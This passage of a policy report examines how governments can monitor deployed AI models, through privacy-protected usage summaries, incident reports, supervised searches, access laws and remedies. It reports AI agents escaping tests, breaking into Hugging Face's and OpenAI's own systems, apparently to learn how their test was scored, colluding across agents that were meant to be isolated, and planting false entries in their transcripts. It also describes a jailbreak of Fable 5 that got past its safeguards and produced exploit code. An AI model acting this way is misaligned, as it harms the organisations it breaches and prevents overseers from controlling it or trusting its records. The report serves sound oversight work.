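2. An AI model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and anything else that could identify someone.
3. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, and then groups the ones that are close together.
4. A model writes a title and description for each group.
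5. The software discards groups that contain too few separate accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.
6. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups, but not the conversations.

Suppose a developer samples one million of its 100 million conversations, groups them by topic, and discards any group that comes from fewer than 1,000 accounts. If 5% of conversations are about homework, the developer can estimate that share to within about 0.04 percentage points. But a kind of misuse found in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear only about ten times in the sample, so the developer would discard it. The full set would contain about 1,000 such conversations, which could matter a great deal if each one was about making a weapon. The developer could lower the limit to ten accounts, but then the description of a group might point to a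 few identifiable people.

A minimum group size doesn't fully protect privacy either. If a group shrinks from 1,001 accounts to 1,000 on the day someone closes their account, anyone who knows about the closure can guess that the person was in the group. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting such leaks, deals with this by adding random noise to the counts. The rule is that, for any result,

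P(result with a person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If each person contributes one conversation, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, and the standard deviation is about 14. Noise of that size is negligible in a count of 50,000 but would hide a group of ten. The noise protects only the counts, so the developer still has to check the written descriptions. Each additional release of figures also weakens the protection.

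Summaries also lose the connections between conversations. Each job in the 2025 spying campaign looked routine, so a summary might have listed many of them as ordinary system administration. An agency that has only the summary can't go back to the accounts and look for a pattern across them, as the developer could. A summary also doesn't show what people did after the conversation, such as whether they took a drug the model had recommended.

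The summarising model can also make errors, such as labelling a novelist's question about poison as a threat. Developers can measure these errors by running the system on invented conversations whose subjects they already know. They also choose which products to include, and OpenAI left business customers out of its study of replayed conversations. An agency that receives a summary should therefore ask how accurate it is and which users it omits.

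### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Two investigations in 2026 show how difficult it can be to find and interpret incidents in a company's records. Both used records of tests inside companies rather than customers' conversations, so they avoided the hardest privacy problem but can't show how often models cause harm in public use.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. AI agents did much of the searching because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

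The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, which had not yet begun. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If a government had asked Anthropic in July how many incidents there had been, an honest answer would have been wrong.

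Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The same outside partner had also built all the tests in which the four occurred, and a different kind of incident might leave fewer of the signs that the first scan looked for.

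The transcripts were hard to interpret even after the right ones had been found. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The company later restarted its models from points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and studied their internal activity. It concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. An agency that had only the transcripts could easily have made the same mistake.

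METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs, but both sides must agree to an extension.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

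OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI says in its technical report that one of its teams had seen agents use the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test but decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The company had relevant records, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand the significance of those records.

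For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

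This was a substantial result for six days' work, and OpenAI repeatedly supplied more data when the researchers asked. But the terms of the investigation left important questions unanswered.

The researchers had too little time to check much of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. They were therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand.

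The visit was meant to last two days. At that stage the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had the larger collection, and they tested how complete it was by choosing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But some transcripts had gaps, and about 7% contained false entries that agents had planted, apparently as small experiments.

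The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The researchers could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

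OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. Six days later, its agents broke into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR did not investigate the break-in. OpenAI has published its own account of the break-in and of how training may have rewarded some of the behaviour. It says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but METR did not check the account or the claim of validation.

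About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the outside researchers could not query. They could run Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out an important kind of experiment. AISI and Anthropic learned a great deal about Mythos 5 by restarting it in the middle of an attack and changing what it knew. METR could report the reasons that the internal model's agents had written down, but could not test in this way whether those reasons had driven their actions.

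OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. It also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR was still able to learn the redacted details, but readers can't judge them.

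METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said this worry had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A government investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

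### Regular figures

The least intrusive way for a government to follow the use of AI is to collect regular totals from companies. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request from AI companies, including these:

| Figure | What it could help a government do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
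| Use by industry | Spot heavy reliance on one model in a critical industry | Could reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applications | Decide which uses to examine first | Could reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| How often products let models use tools | Judge how far AI systems can act on their own | Could reveal how a product works |
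| Refused requests and closed accounts | Estimate the scale of misuse and the strength of safeguards | Could reward companies for detecting less and help attackers |

Totals like these reveal little about individuals if the groups are large, and they are of little use for surveillance. The greater danger is that companies will count in ways that suit them. If a company closes 20,000 accounts for misuse one year and 10,000 the next, misuse may have fallen, or the company may have stopped looking for it. Common definitions and occasional checks of the underlying records would help. An agency could keep commercially sensitive totals confidential, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has sometimes set commercial interests against public safety.

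### Incident reports

An incident report gives details that a total leaves out, such as what a model did, whom it harmed and how the company responded. It needs only the records of one event, so it poses little risk of mass surveillance, although a victim's identity may need protection. Trade secrets are also easier to protect than in a broad search.

The developer has considerable control over what the government sees, because it must notice an incident and decide that it counts. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting duty because the law covers only narrowly defined incidents. A wider definition would not have produced an early report of Anthropic's fourth incident, because the company didn't find it for months. Governments can reduce their dependence on developers by taking reports from other people. Stein and colleagues mention an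 ombudsman who could take reports of harm from the public, and suggest that officials start by monitoring public sources, which takes few resources.

### Questions that the developer answers

An agency could also ask a developer to search its logs and return a number. For example, after finding a new jailbreak in its own tests, the agency might ask how many accounts had used it in the past month. Testing can't reveal that, and no official would have to read a conversation.

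However, narrow questions can become a form of surveillance. An official might ask how many people in one town had discussed a protest, then repeat the question for smaller and smaller areas. Setting a minimum group size and adding noise to the counts make this harder, and a published log of the agency's questions would help outsiders detect abuse.

The developer still runs the search and reports the result, so the agency needs to know which records the search covered, what it counted and how many cases it was likely to miss. Even a company acting in good faith could give a confident wrong answer, as Anthropic's first search showed. Legal demands can at least stop evidence from disappearing. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

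### Supervised searches

In a supervised search, the agency or an evaluator it trusts would choose the search terms and watch staff run the searches on the developer's own computers. The results could leave the company as counts and short, anonymised descriptions. METR's work at OpenAI is the closest recent example, although METR worked by agreement with the company, examined test records and relied on OpenAI's staff to collect the data it requested.

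The agency could test such a search by planting conversations in advance from its own accounts. If it planted 60 and the search found all of them, it could be 95% confident that the search would find at least 95% of similar conversations. This result would not apply to very different conversations, so the agency should vary the language, length and product. It could also trace random records back to their source, as METR did.

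These searches give the developer much less control over what others see, but they carry greater risks for privacy and trade secrets. To check the results, someone will probably have to read a few real conversations, which may belong to innocent people. The agency could limit each search to a stated purpose and require a court's approval before anyone learned a user's identity. It could also let independent evaluators read the conversations so that officials never see them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes auditors who would see companies' confidential information and publish conclusions that others could rely on.

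In *Send Them In*, Leicht also wants the US government to secure access for outside evaluators. He warns that too large a role for national security agencies would concentrate power far from democratic oversight. That is a strong reason not to give an agency that investigates spying unrestricted use of the records of everyone's conversations.

### Resident evaluators

Some proposals would place evaluators inside a company for the long term, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at power plants. Bennett argues that regulators of AI companies need extensive rights to information, continuous monitoring, and staff who get to know one company well. He thinks working on site matters less than people imagine.

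Someone with that knowledge might have connected what OpenAI's team saw in May with the alert in June. But OpenAI's own staff had access to both and missed the connection, so a resident evaluator would also need time, technical skill and a direct way to reach the people who can stop a test.

Private versions of this arrangement have begun. Besides giving a METR team employee-like access, Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement with AI companies on outside evaluation.

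Resident evaluators are the hardest for a developer to mislead with selected records, but they also see the most trade secrets. Their access needn't include users' conversations. If it does, the developer can apply the restrictions it places on its own employees, few of whom need to read those conversations. A resident employed by the government would pose a greater surveillance risk than one from an independent organisation, but would also have more power to demand access.

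Over time, residents may also come to sympathise with the company or depend on its goodwill. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with AI companies. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Rotating residents would help too, though some of the expertise that Bennett values would be lost.

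A sensible system would probably start with regular figures and incident reports, and use supervised searches when those suggest a problem or are inconsistent. Resident evaluators are expensive, so they make most sense at the few companies with the most capable models.

This system would not cover most use of open-weight models. Cloud companies that run them for customers could supply some figures, but for copies on people's own machines, a government has to rely mainly on surveys, victims' reports and criminal investigations.

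## Who can require access after release

A government agency that wants more access to a closed model than customers get, such as usage records or a version without safeguards, must get it from the developer, either by agreement or under a law that requires it. The EU has such a law, while the US and British testing agencies rely on agreements.

| Arrangement | What it gives a government after release | If the developer refuses |
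|---|---|---|
| US agreements with five developers | Tests by agreement, often on versions with reduced safeguards | No announced penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | No new access for testing | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Information, access for evaluation, and orders to reduce a risk or withdraw a model | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
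| British arrangements | Tests by agreement | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of certain serious incidents | Civil penalty for failing to report |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Incident reports, and audits by licensed private organisations | Not yet law |

### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit its new instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't name the earlier partners, but CAISI was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total is now five developers.

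The agreements support assessment after release and also testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret material that they could not enter into a company's ordinary service. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security. Classified testing, together with the reduced-safeguard versions that developers often supply, could give CAISI much deeper access to a released model than any customer has.

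It is less clear how much of this CAISI can count on. NIST's announcement doesn't specify a minimum length for a test, which versions a developer must hand over, or any consequence for refusing. It also doesn't specify whether a developer must tell the centre about a new checkpoint. Without such a duty, a company could cooperate fully on one version of a model after its customers had moved to another.

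### An access window before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". This access period ends before even a staged release begins. GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was due, but if the framework had applied, even the model's 13 days of limited use would have fallen outside the access period.

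The length of the window was disputed. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14.

The framework applies only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology would not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

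The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. The order also creates no new civil liability, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

Some of the order's other provisions could matter after release, but they concern using AI for defence. One directs officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Another sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order doesn't stop the NSA from running its benchmark on a model already on sale, but it gives the agency no new way to obtain a version without safeguards.

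### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that become more intrusive at each step.

The AI Office starts by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can require technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on the model and other material relevant to whether the developer is obeying the law. Conversation logs are not obviously included, so to get figures from them, the AI Office would probably have to link its request to a particular duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

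The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the information is insufficient or if its Scientific Panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, and the AI Office can appoint some of them to carry out the evaluation. The developer must provide access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.

This wording could cover anything from black-box tests to work on the developer's own machines, but it leaves open important details that a developer could dispute. Source code alone would not let anyone run the model, because its abilities are in the weights. It is also unclear whether the AI Office could insist on a version without safeguards, or on a secure interface for reading activations.

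Article 93 allows the Commission to order a developer afterwards to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

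These powers suit testing after release because they still apply once a model has launched. But they may take effect later for older models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period. The powers may also be harder to use on a model that a developer offers only to selected partners or keeps out of Europe.

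### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, says that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

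Many of the requests concerned copyright, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission also wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after public release. The AI Office could use the answers to see where its own tests would add most. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

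When asked in September about the escapes of OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.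 In these two cases, then, the Commission had used only the first of its powers.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies involved were testing their models at the time. People familiar with the cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

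The objection based on the research exemption is strongest for the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released it. It is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale for two days when the attack began. The exemption should rarely be an obstacle if the AI Office wants to test a model that Europeans are already using.

Time is a more practical problem. Unless the Scientific Panel raises an alert, the AI Office normally has to request information and find the reply insufficient before it can evaluate a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had received their requests by mid-October, and the Commission was still assessing their replies more than seven weeks later. AISI's results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview appeared about a month apart. At the Commission's pace, an evaluation could easily begin with a version that customers can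 no longer use.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must show in another way that they comply.

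The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, covers testing after release in more detail than the American order does. Signatories must keep gathering information about a model's abilities, behaviour and effects once it is on the market. The chapter suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, searching public forums for patterns of misuse, and logging use in ways that protect privacy.

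Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide access through an API or on their own premises. They may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. A model is exempt if it is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or safer.

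This would solve several problems for outside testers, who could use a helpful-only model for months after launch without fearing a ban. But the Code requires access only for an "adequate" number of evaluators, and developers choose them from the applicants. Charnock and colleagues found the rules for evaluations in general similarly vague. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't explain what an evaluator would get in each case.

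The access is also for independent evaluators, and a government agency doesn't automatically count as one. The AI Office can ask how a signatory has carried out its promises, and appears to be doing so, judging by the questions it sent in August. To run a test itself over the developer's objection, it has to rely on Article 92.

### Britain's voluntary system

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. On 8 July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he pointed to AISI's early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. By early August, the government had not committed to legislating.

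AISI reportedly had no early access to Mythos 5.1 two months later, which weakens the argument that a law is unnecessary because the companies already cooperate. But AISI had deep access to that model by October, also without a law.

The British debate is mostly about testing before release. A law with that scope would have covered Mythos 5.1 in September, but it would give AISI no right to examine a later checkpoint or a product that had gained new tools. eWeek notes that legislators would have to decide whether a test covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, network access and permission to act. That choice matters even more after release, because developers and their customers keep changing what the agent can access.

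### Reportable incidents in California

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office but gives the state no right to test a model. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same term more broadly (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

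| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights or gains unauthorised access to them | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same |

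SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or losses on that scale from the Hugging Face breach, so the only remaining ground for requiring a report was deception. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI would also have had to conclude that their conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues cite the breach as an example of how little the law requires developers to report.

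OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. Two governments that regulate the same company can therefore start with very different knowledge of the same event.

The breach might well have been reportable as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act's definition. Agents that leave a closed test and break into another company seem to fit the ordinary meaning of that phrase, though the Act's final wording could narrow the definition.

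### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the same day. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no later action as of early September.

A recent incident helped the sponsors make their case. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The sponsors also want a single set of national rules in place of separate state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the rules would cover transparency, independent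 audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and vary with the size of the developer.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including those for licensing. An earlier draft, described by Cybersecurity Dive, would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor and give it sufficient access to company materials. The auditor would have reported to CAISI.

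Such an audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. It could reveal that a company failed to retest a model after an important update. It might not involve running the model, and the access to "company materials" in the draft doesn't clearly include a version of the model without safeguards. The bill would give the government better information about released models, but CAISI's successor might depend on agreements for its own tests as much as CAISI does now.

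### Agreement or compulsion

Voluntary access can be fast. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. NIST says the American agreements were written to be flexible so that the centre could respond quickly to new advances. Formal enforcement tends to be slower. Christoph gives the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in 2023, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year.

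Supporters of voluntary testing also expect companies to be more candid. An engineer who wants help with a safeguard has good reason to explain its weak points, whereas a company that fears a fine may have its lawyers answer only the exact question. This is plausible and fits AISI's work with OpenAI, but the EU's experience suggests that relying on it is risky. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had the chance to volunteer what the AI Office needed, but it still found their documents insufficient.

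The case for compulsory testing is that developers can otherwise refuse. In spring 2026, the EU wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

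Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before the deadline, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The deadline may have encouraged the offer, but public pressure or a wish to help Europe's defenders may have too.

Developers can also give outside testers too little time or limit what they may examine. AISI had only three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI limited what outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had a security reason for blocking access to the main model involved, but a legal right of access would at least have let someone else decide whether that reason was good enough.

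The power to require access can't replace skilled staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to get its engineers to volunteer the details that save an evaluator weeks of work.

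The power to compel testing probably matters more after release than before it. Before a launch, a government has leverage even without a law, because the developer wants the launch to go smoothly. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch of GPT-5.6, although the executive order did not require it to. Once the model is on sale, the developer gains much less from another test, which might uncover an expensive problem. It still has some reason to cooperate because it will want goodwill for its next model, which may be why AISI and CAISI have had good access to released products so far.

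Voluntary cooperation and legal compulsion can also work together. The AI Act lets the Commission hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it demands access or orders measures. Britain or the US could do something similar with a fairly short law. Its most useful provisions for testing after release would be a duty on developers to tell the agency when a model or its safeguards change substantially, and a right for the agency to test the new version with the safeguards on and off.

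## What follows from a finding: fixes, publication and secrecy

A government agency that finds a flaw in a closed model can't fix it, because the developer controls the servers. The agency reports the flaw, and the developer usually chooses the remedy. The table lists the main remedies from lightest to heaviest.

| Remedy | Example | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 | OpenAI, after CAISI's report |
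| Stricter classifier | Anthropic blocked a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic, working with the US government |
| Account checks | Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 spying campaign | Anthropic |
| Restricted access | Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations on 26 June 2026, before anyone else | The US government |
| Return to an earlier version | OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 | OpenAI |
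| Withdrawal | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, to comply with a US government order |

Developers often combine remedies, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the earlier version. Restoring an earlier version works only if that version lacks the flaw, which is likely if a recent update caused the flaw but unlikely if a whole generation of models has it.

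### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. With better account checks, it might have kept the models running for Americans. On their face, the controls also barred AISI's British staff from testing the models.

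Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company said that the government's letter did not detail the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. In Anthropic's later tests, older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration code.

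If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. The tests come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, but other researchers could repeat them on the public models. The government's best argument for acting anyway was probably that, three days after the launch, officials might reasonably worry that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one. Anthropic replied that outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

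Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model keeps the underlying ability and that a filter built for one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. Anthropic sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it, so for this technique the classifier helps only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request.

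The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic didn't say how many. Because attacks are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block many more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and a classifier blocks 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests. It would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests.

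CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Who can order a remedy

The Fable 5 case shows that the US government, like the European Commission, can stop a released model, though the US used export controls rather than an AI law. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

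A shared scale for judging jailbreaks would help officials decide how strongly to react. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain the technique?

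Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same work. The draft promises immediate action only against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It doesn't say what score would justify withdrawing a model. The companies writing it would benefit from a high threshold, so an agency would need to score some jailbreaks itself.

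Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. An agency can then check whether a fix works and whether it blocks too much legitimate use.

### When a result comes too late

Testing a model after release can't undo harm it has already caused. An attacker who has stolen a secret or obtained instructions for a weapon still has them after the flaw is fixed. Many people had already seen Grok's sexualised images by the time X restricted the image feature. If the main danger is a single catastrophe, finding the flaw a month after launch may be too late to prevent it.

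The objection is also strong for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. An agency that wants to influence the release has to test the model before then.

It is much weaker when harm accumulates slowly and the developer can correct the product. If a flaw causes harm at a steady rate, the share that a repair prevents is

1 − (days to find the flaw + days to fix it) / days the model is in use

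If a model is in use for a year and a flaw causes harm at a steady rate, finding the flaw after 30 days and fixing it in one day would prevent about 92% of the harm. If the fix took 30 days, it would still prevent about 84%. Real harm is often less steady. The Grok images came in a sudden surge, so a fix a few weeks later would have been too late to prevent most of it.

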